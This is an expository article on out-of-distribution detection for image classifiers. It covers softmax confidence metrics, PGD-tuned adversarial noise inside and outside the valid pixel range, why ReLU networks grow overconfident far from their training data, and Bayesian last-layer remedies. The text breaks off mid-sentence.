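# Adversarial noise outside the image space as a test of out-of-distribution detectors

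## Confidence, out-of-distribution detection and the image space

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, whatever the picture shows. A network trained to read handwritten digits will label a photograph of a shoe as a digit, because it has no other labels. The shoe is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one that does not come from the distribution that supplied the training data. OOD detection is the task of flagging such inputs before anybody relies on the label. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) distinguishes it from two related tasks. In open-set recognition, the unfamiliar images belong to held-out classes of the same dataset, and in anomaly detection, the training set itself may contain some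 abnormal samples. In OOD detection, the unfamiliar input may come from a different source entirely.

Researchers usually test OOD detectors on images from other datasets. They can also test them on adversarial noise, which an attacker makes by adjusting random pixels to maximize the classifier's confidence. The attacker can keep the noise within the range of valid pixel values or let it go far outside. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) ran the same attack both ways in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* and found that a method can do well in one case and badly in the other.

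### Confidence as a detection score

A classifier with K classes ends in K numbers, the logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If f_k(x) is the logit of class k on input x, the probability of class k is

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / (exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)))

and the confidence is the largest of the K probabilities. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and the confidence is 66.5%. Multiply the three logits by five and the confidence becomes 99.3%. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. Confidence therefore depends only on the gaps between logits, and anything that widens the gaps raises it, whether or not the input resembles a member of the winning class. It cannot fall below 1/K, which is 10% for ten classes and 1%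 for a hundred.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) identified the fast growth of the exponential as a frequent cause of unwarranted high confidence. Their classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. But they found that OOD inputs tend to get lower confidence than real test images, and a detector needs only that difference. The rule they proposed has been a baseline ever since. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form, in which a detector accepts an image x as in-distribution if its score s(x) ≥ τ and rejects it as OOD otherwise. In the baseline, the score is the confidence, and τ is a threshold that the user picks.

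The experiments use three main metrics. Mean maximum confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a test set, in percent, and should be low on OOD inputs. The other two treat in-distribution inputs as the positive class, so the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real test images that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Both rates rise as the threshold τ falls. FPR at 95% TPR is the FPR at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of the real images. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR for every threshold. It equals the probability, in percent, that a randomly drawn real image scores higher than a randomly drawn OOD input, with ties counted as half. A value of 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing.

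The invented numbers below illustrate the metrics for a classifier given four real images, four random noise images and four noise images that an attacker has tuned.

| Inputs | Confidence on each (%) | MMC | AUROC against real images | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 99, 97, 93, 85 | 93.5 | – | – |
| Random noise | 88, 75, 60, 40 | 65.75 | 93.75 | 25 |
| Tuned noise | 100, 99.9, 99.8, 98 | 99.4 | 6.25 | 100 |

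Four real images and four noise images make sixteen pairs. With random noise, the real image has the higher confidence in fifteen of them, and in the other the real image has 85% and the noise image 88%. With tuned noise, the real image has the higher confidence in only one pair, 99% against 98%, so the AUROC is 1/16, or 6.25%. To accept at least 95% of the four real images, the detector has to accept all four, so τ is 85%. At that threshold it also accepts one random noise image and all four tuned ones.

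An AUROC near 0 is much worse than guessing, because the detector almost always ranks noise above real images. Reversing the rule to reject the most confident inputs would catch the tuned noise, but it would also accept most of the random noise and reject the real images that the classifier handles best. Values this low occur in practice. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports an AUROC of 0.4 on tuned noise for a plain network, meaning one with ordinary training and a single fixed set of weights, trained on the SVHN dataset of house numbers.

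It helps to read MMC and AUROC together, because two classifiers can have the same MMC on noise but different AUROCs. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the MMC on Gaussian noise was 77% both for a classifier of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and for a classifier of CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes), but the AUROC was 97 for CIFAR-10 and 88 for CIFAR-100. A detector can tolerate more confidence on noise when the classifier is more confident on real images.

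Papers differ on which class they count as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, uses OOD inputs as the positive class. This leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as the sign of the score changes too, but it can change the FPR at 95%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) points out that some studies fix the share of OOD inputs caught at 95% and report the share of real inputs wrongly rejected, which is not comparable with the FPR at 95% defined above.

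### Raising the confidence of an input

The usual tool for the attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied to real images. Their subject was the familiar adversarial example, a picture almost indistinguishable from a natural one that nevertheless gets the wrong label. The attacker starts from a real picture x and may change each pixel value by at most ε. The pictures within reach form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, and a standard radius is 8/255, about 0.03 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. One step of the attack runs as follows. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, in other words how the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Every pixel then moves by a fixed step size η, up where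 the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Lastly a projection onto the ball pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its starting value back to the limit. In symbols,

x_new = Π_ball( x_old + η · sign(gradient) )

and the attacker repeats this for some tens or hundreds of steps, often from several random starting points within the ball.

The loss of a network has many local peaks, so whether such a search gets close to the worst case is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the worst case for real images and small radii, but it applies to noise only by analogy. A low confidence after PGD on noise therefore means that this search did not find a high one, and a higher one may still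 exist nearby.

Hein and colleagues applied the attack to noise images. Half of their starting images were training images with the pixels shuffled, and half had every pixel drawn uniformly at random. They blurred each image to give the noise some coarse structure, then stretched the contrast to fill the range from 0 to 1 again. They used PGD to maximize the logarithm of the largest class probability, which has the same maxima as the confidence itself. For testing they used ε = 0.3 and 200 steps of 0.0075. Kristiadi and colleagues also used ε = 0.3, but started from 2,000 images of uniform noise and took 40 steps of 0.1.

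A radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the standard 8/255 and would visibly spoil a photograph. This hardly matters for noise, which contains no object to preserve, and Hein and colleagues saw nothing resembling a training image in the noise after tuning. Any label is therefore wrong, and only the classifier's confidence matters. An adversarial example, by contrast, does belong to one of the classes, so a confident answer would be fine if it were correct.

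The "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) are a precursor of both attacks. They were unrecognisable to people, but the best networks of the day classified them with 99.99% confidence. The images came from evolutionary search or gradient ascent and did not have to be small changes to a real picture.

Lorenz and colleagues separate attacks that target only the classifier from attacks that aim to fool the OOD detector. When confidence is the detection score, tuning noise to raise confidence is an attack of the second kind, because it raises the number that the detector compares with τ. Attacking the classifier with a perturbed real picture can also damage the detector as a side effect. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), the AUROC of confidence for telling clean images from attacked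 ones was 37.0 at a radius of 2/255, 10.5 at 4/255 and 2.3 at 8/255, because PGD had made the classifier very confident in the wrong class. These figures are similar to those for tuned noise, but they come from pictures very close to the training distribution. Hein and colleagues report the two cases separately, as "adversarial noise" and "adversarial samples".

### The image space and the two projections

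Each pixel value in a digital picture has a minimum and a maximum, conventionally rescaled to 0 and 1. A picture with d values is therefore a point in the set [0,1]^d, called the image space. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, d is 3,072, because it has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. A network can also process inputs outside the image space. Its first layer can multiply its weights by 11.2 as easily as by 0.4, although no picture has a value of 11.2 on this scale. Many systems also shift and rescale pixel values just before the first layer, so the numbers that enter the network may be negative even for an ordinary photograph. The limits of 0 and 1 apply to the picture before that step. They also matter for theory, because the theorem that Hein and colleagues proved about distant inputs requires an unbounded input space.

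Projection onto the image space clips pixel values, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Projection onto the ball instead limits how far a pixel may move from its starting value. Suppose a noise pixel starts at 0.85 and ε is 0.3, so the ball allows values from 0.55 to 1.15. If gradient steps push the pixel above 1.15, projection onto the ball brings it back to 1.15, and clipping to the image space then brings it down to 1.

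Croce and Hein (2021) point out in *Mind the Box* that an attacker restricted to valid images works in the intersection of the ball and the box, which can have quite a different shape from the ball alone. This matters little in practice for ℓ∞ balls. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) contains a proof that clipping to the ℓ∞ ball and to the box, in either order, gives the exact nearest point of the intersection. This fails in general for ℓ2 balls, which limit the straight-line distance. For ℓ1 balls, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, Croce and Hein showed that projecting onto the ball and then the box keeps the attacker from reaching part of the allowed set. The noise attacks described above use ℓ∞, so two clips suffice.

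The two operations are also separate in software. The PGD code in CleverHans, an open library of attacks, clips to the ball at every step but clips to a pixel range only if the user supplies a minimum or a maximum. Unprojected adversarial noise results when the attacker leaves that range unset and starts from noise far outside the box. "Unprojected" refers only to the image space. The attack still projects onto the ball, so the tuned noise stays within ε per pixel of its starting point. The noise is far from the data because the tester multiplies ordinary noise by a large scale factor α before the attack begins.

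Three pixels are enough to see what this does. Let a noise image consist of the values (0.40, 0.02, 0.70), a medium grey, a near-black and a light grey. With α = 28 it becomes

28 × (0.40, 0.02, 0.70) = (11.2, 0.56, 19.6)

and clipping to the image space gives (1, 0.56, 1). The factor is a realistic one, as Hein and colleagues needed a median α of 28.1 to bring their plain SVHN network to 99.9% confidence on uniform noise. Scaling has kept the proportions of the image, so that the third value is still 35 times the second. Clipping has destroyed them. The clipped image is white, medium grey and white, and it is no longer a multiple of the noise it came from. For a whole image of uniform noise the effect is stronger still, because every pixel above 1/28 ends up at 1, and that is about 96% of them. What remains is an almost uniformly white picture with scattered darker specks. A classifier may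 respond to it quite differently than to (11.2, 0.56, 19.6), and neither response allows one to infer the other.

With ε = 0.3, a PGD attack that starts from the scaled noise and drops the image-space projection can move the pixels within the ranges 10.9 to 11.5, 0.26 to 0.86 and 19.3 to 19.9. If it starts from the clipped image and keeps both projections, the ranges are 0.7 to 1, 0.26 to 0.86 and 0.7 to 1, so the two searches have no point in common. An attack that starts from the scaled noise can't respect both limits, because no value is both within 0.3 of 11.2 and at most 1, so a tester has to give up either the distance limit or legal pixels.

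Valid-image adversarial noise tests whether an attacker who can submit only valid image files could find, close to a random noise image, another noise image that the detector accepts as in-distribution. Unprojected adversarial noise tests whether confidence far from the training data falls as α grows, and whether it stays low when an attacker searches around a distant point for the highest confidence. Far-away noise without an attack tests only whether confidence falls as α grows.

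## Why a ReLU classifier becomes certain far from its training data

Hein and colleagues proved that, as the scale factor α grows, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction for a large family of networks, namely those whose nonlinear operations are made of straight pieces. The best known of these operations is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

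### Where a ray ends

A ReLU network alternates affine steps, which multiply the incoming numbers by weights and add constants called biases, with ReLU steps. For a given input, each hidden unit is either active, so that ReLU multiplies its value by 1, or inactive, so that ReLU multiplies it by 0. Once this on-off pattern is fixed, nothing nonlinear remains, and the whole network reduces to

f(z) = V z + a

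where V is a matrix with one row per class and one column per pixel value, and a holds one constant per class. Convolutions, residual connections and average pooling are affine too, and max pooling and the leaky ReLU consist of straight pieces, so the reduction also works for ordinary convolutional classifiers. Batch normalisation does not interfere, because at test time it only shifts and divides by constants stored during training.

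A different on-off pattern gives a different V and a. The inputs that share a pattern form a region, and each unit's condition confines that region to one side of a flat boundary. Each region is therefore convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. N hidden units allow at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing α. The points αx form a ray that starts at the origin. Once the ray has left a region it cannot come back, because the line between the two visits would have to lie inside the region. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must enter a last one and stay there. In that region the logit of class k is a straight line in α,

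f_k(αx) = α s_k + a_k, with slope s_k = v_k · x

where v_k is the row of V for class k. Let k* be the class with the steepest slope. Its probability is

p_k*(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−[α (s_k* − s_l) + a_k* − a_l]))

with the sum running over the other classes l. Every slope difference in the brackets is positive, so each exponential shrinks to 0 as α grows and the probability tends to 1. What x shows plays no part in the argument, and neither does its distance from any particular training image.

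The proof requires one class to have a strictly steeper slope than all the others. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that V has no two identical rows in any region. Two different rows can still give equal slopes, but only if x is perpendicular to their difference, which has probability zero for a randomly drawn x, so the theorem holds for "almost any" x. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the exception with a classifier that has one input and three classes, in which the two largest logits have the same slope. Confidence then levels off at a value set by their offsets, 50% if the offsets are equal and 73% if they differ by 1. To escape the theorem entirely, a network would need such ties in every unbounded region. Hein and colleagues found this hard to imagine in a normally trained network and knew of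 no way to enforce it in training.

### A worked example, and why temperature does not help

Suppose there are two classes and, in the last region, the steeper class's logit minus the other's is 0.4α − 1. The table gives the resulting confidence. Its last column applies temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. Here T = 10.

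| α | Logit gap | Confidence (%) | Confidence with T = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 64.6 | 51.5 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 95.3 | 57.4 |
| 20 | 7 | 99.9 | 66.8 |
| 200 | 79 | 100.0 | 99.96 |

At α = 1 the classifier favours the other class, so confidence first falls to 50%, where the two logits cross, and then climbs. A tester who stopped at α = 2.5 would conclude that scaling makes this classifier less sure. A fall in confidence at moderate α is therefore no evidence about the limit. The theorem does not give the α at which the climb is complete, and the measured values differ widely between datasets.

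Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence. It divides the slope of the gap by T, but any positive slope still takes the gap to infinity as α grows. With two classes it does not change the AUROC, because confidence increases with the size of the gap and dividing all gaps by the same number preserves their ranking. With more classes, the ranking can change, but confidence still approaches the same limit. Hein and colleagues add that a well-known detector built on temperature scaling first nudges the input in the direction of rising confidence, which further raises confidence in the wrong answer. Rejecting low-confidence inputs fails too, since these inputs have high confidence. Hein and colleagues concluded that the solution has to lie in the architecture.

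The same algebra gives a bound on what an attack can add on a plain ReLU network. If each pixel may change by at most ε, and the resulting ε-ball stays within the last region, the attacker can change the gap by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between two rows of V. This bound is the same at every α, while the gap keeps growing, so far enough out the attack is unnecessary.

### Scaling only some of the inputs

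Not every input has to be scaled. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, considered a network that predicts a disease stage from a brain scan and a date. The scan stays in its usual range, but the date can lie arbitrarily far from the training period. They argue that the fixed inputs add a constant to each unit of the first layer, which acts as an extra bias, so the network reduces to a smaller ReLU network whose inputs all grow.

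Their corollary requires only that the rows of V differ in some column, which is slightly too weak. A classifier that ignores the date can have rows that differ in the scan columns but not in the date column, and changing the date then leaves its confidence unchanged. The rows have to differ in the columns for the scaled inputs. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) states this condition for a single scaled input.

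Hoffmann and Klein tested the prediction on simulated patients with ten disease scores. Their network without Bayesian averaging was right 78% of the time within the training period and 14% of the time outside it. Outside the period, its expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence, was 0.64. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence there was therefore roughly 78%.

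A simpler ReLU classifier trained on real scans from 2005 to 2008 had a calibration error of 0.10 on test scans from those years, 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022 and 0.55 on scans from 2023 to 2025. The two later test sets held only 92 and 11 observations. The classifier's accuracy also fell sharply, which raises the calibration error even if confidence does not change, so these results are consistent with the theorem but do not isolate its effect.

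### Radial basis functions, and the limit to bounded images

Some classifiers behave well far from the data. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each training point x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ c_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from every training point all the bumps are close to 0. So are all the logits, and equal logits give equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues turned this familiar observation into a theorem with an explicit distance. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let C be the largest value, over pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights c. If

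r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( C / log(1 + Kε) )

then every one of the K class probabilities lies within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1, C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 6.96. Any input at least 2.64 from all training points then gets a confidence between 10% and 11%. The guarantee holds in all directions and names its distance, whereas the ReLU theorem only asserts that a sufficient α exists. The authors called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

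They also noted that the ReLU theorem does not apply directly to images, because it needs an unbounded domain. Along a ray, a noise image whose brightest value is 0.8 leaves the image space at α = 1.25, where the confidence in the example above is 62%. The rise from 62% to 99.9% occurs only on inputs that no image file can contain.

The theorem therefore neither predicts overconfidence on valid images nor rules it out. Vernekar and colleagues point out that a single steep enough slope produces high confidence at a short distance, and Hein and colleagues found their plain networks overconfident even on scaled noise clipped back to valid pixel values. Vernekar's group also tried a bounded example in two dimensions, with two classes of points around (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They trained a ReLU network to be unsure on OOD points just outside the two clusters. Many distant points in a test square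 reaching to 50 in each direction still got high confidence, although the inventors of this training scheme had expected the uncertainty to spread outwards. The network was unsure across the square when the OOD training points covered it.

### Entropy, dropout and ensembles

Using the entropy of the class probabilities instead of confidence does not avoid this problem for a single network. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, and as one probability tends to 1 it tends to 0, the value it has for the most certain predictions on real images. Vernekar and colleagues drew this corollary.

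Ulmer and Cinà extended the question to methods that average several networks, which are either separately trained copies (an ensemble) or versions of one network with randomly chosen units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). They analysed four measures: confidence, the variance of the class probabilities across the networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and mutual information. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and it is high when each network is sure but they disagree. The proof scales one input at a time and assumes that V has no zero entries in the region where each network ends up. Under these conditions the gradient of every measure vanishes, so the scores stop responding to further changes in the input.

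The score converges along a single ray under weaker conditions. Each member's logits eventually become linear in α, so its probabilities converge with or without ties, and the four measures are continuous functions of those probabilities.

An ensemble's uncertainty scores can level off at useful values far from the training data. Suppose five networks each choose between two classes, and an input is so far out that every network is certain. If all five agree, the average confidence is 100% and the variance, entropy and mutual information are all 0, exactly as for an easy real image. If they split three to two, the confidence is 60%, the variance is 0.24, and the entropy and mutual information are both 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. A detector would catch the inputs that split the networks and miss those on which they agree. So the theorem does not by itself establish that ensembles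 fail, because that depends on how often the members agree far from the training data.

Ulmer and Cinà's experiments address that question only in two dimensions, on a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all showed large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. The effect was less visible in an anchored ensemble, whose training pushes its members to differ. The assumption about zero entries failed at about 6.3% of the plotted points for one classifier, all of them in one unbounded region. It can fail where a decision boundary runs parallel to an axis, because moving along such a boundary does not change the prediction. Ulmer and Cinà expect other failures to be rare in ReLU networks. Their argument does not cover categorical inputs, which cannot grow without limit.

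### What other detection scores do on the same ray

Many detectors use the logits or the last hidden layer instead of the confidence. The straight-line form also determines how those scores behave. The results in this part are derived from that form, not measured.

The maximum logit is the largest of the K logits, and the energy score is log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)). High values of either score indicate in-distribution inputs. The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, so for large α both scores move in the same direction, which depends on the sign of the largest logit slope. In version A of the earlier example, the logits are 0.3α and −0.1α + 1, and both scores rise for large α. In version B, the logits are −0.1α and −0.5α + 1, and both scores fall. The gap between the logits is 0.4α − 1 in both versions.

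| α | Confidence, A and B (%) | Maximum logit, A | Energy score, A | Maximum logit, B | Energy score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.1 | 1.5 | 1.81 | −0.5 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 95.3 | 3 | 3.05 | −1 | −0.95 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 6 | 6.00 | −2 | −2.00 |

In version B, both scores would eventually flag the input, although the classifier is certain of its label. Version A is more likely. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients for the K logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weight rows, and weight decay shrinks the sum left by random initialization. If the rows add up to zero, so do the slopes, and the largest slope must be positive unless all of them are zero. Maximum logit and energy then rise without limit as the noise moves farther away, so the detector ranks sufficiently distant noise above every real image.

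A feature-distance detector measures how far the values in the last hidden layer, h, lie from the average features of each class, and rejects inputs that are far from all of them. In the last region, h also follows a straight line, h(αx) = αu + b, so this distance grows in proportion to α if u is not zero. When the theorem applies, u cannot be zero, because each slope s_k is the product of u with the last layer's weights for class k, and u = 0 would make all the slopes equal. As α grows, the confidence therefore approaches 100%, but the feature distance goes to infinity and the detector eventually rejects the input. The exceptions are distances that ignore some directions in feature space, if u happens to lie in them.

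Some detectors divide the features by their length and compare only directions. As α grows, h/‖h‖ tends to u/‖u‖, so every such score approaches a constant, which may be high or low. The same holds for logits divided by their length. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) contains a related proposition, that lengthening the logit vector without changing its direction raises the softmax confidence and leaves the predicted class unchanged. Scaling the input has the same effect in the limit. Dividing by the length keeps the score from growing with distance, but removes the one quantity that could have indicated the distance.

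### Smooth activations and layer normalisation

Many current networks use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which approaches ReLU for large positive and large negative inputs and curves in between. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU. The curved part should matter less and less along a ray, because almost every unit's input moves far into one of the two tails. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that the extension from ReLU is not automatic. The GELU network that they trained to reproduce x² diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens on one side, because a network has units facing both ways and some are active in either direction. Sigmoid units have bounded outputs, which limits how large the logits can get. Vernekar and colleagues found fewer distant points with high confidence in sigmoid networks than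 in ReLU networks, but they still found some.

Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, breaks the straight-line form. For each input separately, it subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose three units have the values (2α, 1, α). The normalised values are (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) at α = 1, (1.25, −1.20, −0.04) at α = 10, and (1.23, −1.22, −0.00) at α = 100, which is close to their limit. Moving a distant input even further away therefore barely changes the numbers that later layers receive. If all signals pass through the normalisation, the logits are bounded, and confidence stays below 100%.

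Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence on a regression task. They proved that without layer normalisation, there is always some training set for which the expected output grows without limit away from the data, whereas a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set. The guarantee depends on gradient descent, since they also show that some weights that fit the data equally well make the output of a network with layer normalisation arbitrarily large.

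Their experiments used ordinary finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. On one-dimensional toy functions, the network without normalisation continued its last trend in a straight line, while the normalised networks soon levelled off. They then trained networks on small proteins and tested them on proteins with a larger surface area. The networks explained 0.50 of the variance with layer normalisation and 0.31 without it, compared with about 0.6 for both on small proteins. The position of the normalisation made little difference.

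Bounding a classifier's logits does not by itself prevent high confidence. In the worked example, a logit gap of 7 already gives 99.9% confidence, and a bound may allow a larger gap. With layer normalisation, the proof that confidence must reach 100% no longer applies, but there is no proof that confidence falls instead. If the detector uses features taken after the normalisation, feature distance is also no longer guaranteed to grow.

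The usual vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each into a vector, and predicts the label from an additional vector that does not come from the image. Only the patch vectors grow with α. The additional vector collects information from them through attention, but layer normalisation first removes their scale, so the collected information is bounded. By this derivation, the logits converge to fixed values as α grows, and the confidence may level off at any value.

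*Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of transformers' overconfidence to attention, because standard attention barely preserves distances between inputs when the input domain is unbounded. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing every layer normalisation from GPT-2 Medium lowered the average entropy of its predictions from 2.86 to 2.53 and made it overconfident. A few neurons in the last block raise all logits by nearly the same amount, which has almost no effect on the softmax output. They can moderate confidence only through layer normalisation, so they had no effect once it was removed. The experiment used only inputs near the training data.

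### Evidence that networks become less sure

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites both the view that ReLU is a core reason for overconfidence far from the data and the finding that recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. The two are compatible, because good calibration on ordinary test images does not determine how a model behaves at large α.

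*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) is the more direct challenge. It reports tests of convolutional networks on images and a transformer on text, using eight datasets and shifts such as blur, noise, sketches in place of photographs, and unfamiliar subclasses. As the test data got further from the training data, the predictions got closer to one constant answer, roughly the class frequencies in the training set. For a balanced dataset, that answer has the lowest possible confidence.

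The paper traces the drift to the hidden layers. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that align poorly with the few directions the weights respond to, so the features shrink from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. The trends were similar with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and neither.

The two results are compatible, because Kang and colleagues did not scale their inputs without limit, and their theoretical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1. The logit gap has a small slope along an unfamiliar direction. If the slope in the worked example were 0.004 instead of 0.4, the gap would reach 7 at α = 2,000 instead of 20. The classifier's confidence would fall until about α = 250 and then rise toward 100%. A ReLU network can therefore be unsure about every unfamiliar photograph in a benchmark and certain about the same photographs multiplied by a large enough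 number.

The drift towards caution also had exceptions. Small adversarial changes to real MNIST digits made a classifier's features larger than on clean digits and moved its predictions away from the constant answer. The authors suspect that the attack pushes inputs in directions the weights respond to. Noise tuned to raise confidence would exploit the same directions, so a classifier's low confidence on unfamiliar pictures is a poor guide to how confident it will be under attack.

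## Theoretical guarantees and the region each one covers

Several methods come with a proof that confidence stays low on some part of the input space outside the training data. The part covered matters when testing with tuned noise, because a proof for the limit of large α does not bound the confidence an attacker can reach with valid images, and a proof for small changes to valid images does not cover α = 2,000.

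### A Gaussian over the last layer's weights

Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, although the data would usually allow a range of values. A Bayesian method represents this range with a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. Of the versions that Kristiadi and colleagues tested, last-layer Laplace needs the least computation. It keeps all layers of a trained network fixed except the last and puts a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights. The Gaussian's mean μ is the trained weights, and its covariance Σ is the inverse of the curvature of the training objective at μ, so the distribution is narrow in directions that the data constrain strongly and wide in the others. For CIFAR-10, computing Σ took 23 seconds, and the time to predict the test set rose from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds.

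With two classes, the network needs only one output, the logit gap between them. Let h be the values in the last hidden layer for some input. The gap is then Gaussian with mean μ·h and variance hᵀΣh. No exact formula exists for the average of the class probability over this Gaussian, but a standard approximation gives

confidence ≈ logistic( |μ·h| / √(1 + (π/8) hᵀΣh) ), with logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

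With zero variance, this equals the plain network's confidence. A larger variance brings the confidence closer to 50% but never changes the predicted label, so two-class accuracy stays the same.

In the last region of a ray, h(αx) = αu + b. The mean of the gap therefore grows linearly in α, and so does its standard deviation. Their ratio tends to a constant, and the confidence tends to

logistic( |μ·u| / √((π/8) uᵀΣu) )

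In the worked example, the gap was 0.4α − 1. If its variance is 0.25α² (a standard deviation of 0.5α), then as α grows, the argument of the logistic function tends to 0.4/√(0.25π/8) = 1.28 and the confidence tends to 78.2%. At α = 20, the confidence is 75.1%, compared with 99.9% for the plain network.

Far enough out, each network drawn from the Gaussian gives nearly all the probability to one class, as each member of an ensemble does, so the limit of the average confidence is the share of draws that predict the winning class. In the example, a draw predicts that class if its slope is positive. The slope has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.5, so this happens with probability 78.8%. The limit of 78.2% differs slightly because it was calculated with an approximation.

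Kristiadi and colleagues bounded the limit for every direction x at once:

limit ≤ logistic( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min(Σ)) )

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the weight vector, and λ_min(Σ) is the Gaussian's variance in its narrowest direction. The bound follows from two inequalities, |μ·u| ≤ ‖μ‖‖u‖ and uᵀΣu ≥ λ_min(Σ)‖u‖². It is always below 100%, and the proof does not require Σ to come from the data. When the researchers used a Gaussian of equal width in all directions, confidence far from the training points again levelled off below 100%, but confidence near them no longer followed their structure.

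### Why the constant can still be high

A bound below 100% can be extremely close to it. If ‖μ‖ = 2, the bound is 96.1% when λ_min(Σ) = 1 and about one part in 10¹⁴ below 100% when λ_min(Σ) = 0.01.

The two inequalities hold for any feature vector h, so the bound also applies to real images. It therefore can't be lower than the confidence on the most confident real image, and can't by itself show that a detector ranks far-away noise below real images. The actual limit in a given direction may be much lower than the bound, but that has to be measured.

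The limit on confidence can be lowered by raising the prior variance, which sets how widely the weights may vary before the data constrain them. This also lowers confidence on real images. The effect is bounded because the posterior variance in each direction can't exceed the inverse of the curvature that the data produce there. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance that best combined a good fit to held-out real images with high uncertainty on uniform noise.

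The theorem covers only two classes, and according to the paper, extending it to more is not straightforward, even with the known approximations for that case. The voting argument does extend to more classes. If the Gaussian has some width in every direction and u is not zero, each class has some chance of having the steepest slope, so no class can win every vote, but one class could still win 99.99% of them.

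In the ten-class measurements on uniform noise at α = 2,000, last-layer Laplace had a mean maximum confidence (MMC) of 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and 99.9% for MNIST. The CIFAR-10 value is nearly as low as the method can produce, because the predictions average 100 random draws. Even if each draw picked one of the ten classes at random, the most common class would get about 15% on average. For MNIST, the authors suspect that the eigenvalues of Σ are too small, and they tentatively attribute this to the architecture and the training procedure.

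### Variance that grows as α³

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) traced the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of hidden units. Each unit grows at most linearly as an input is scaled by α, so the variance of the output grows at most as α². For confidence to fall to 1/K, the standard deviation has to grow faster than the mean.

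Their remedy is a set of units that keep switching on as the input moves outwards. Consider a single input value x, and place a ReLU unit at every position c > 0, so that the unit at c has the value x − c once x has passed it. If all the units have independent random weights of equal spread, the variance of their sum at x is proportional to

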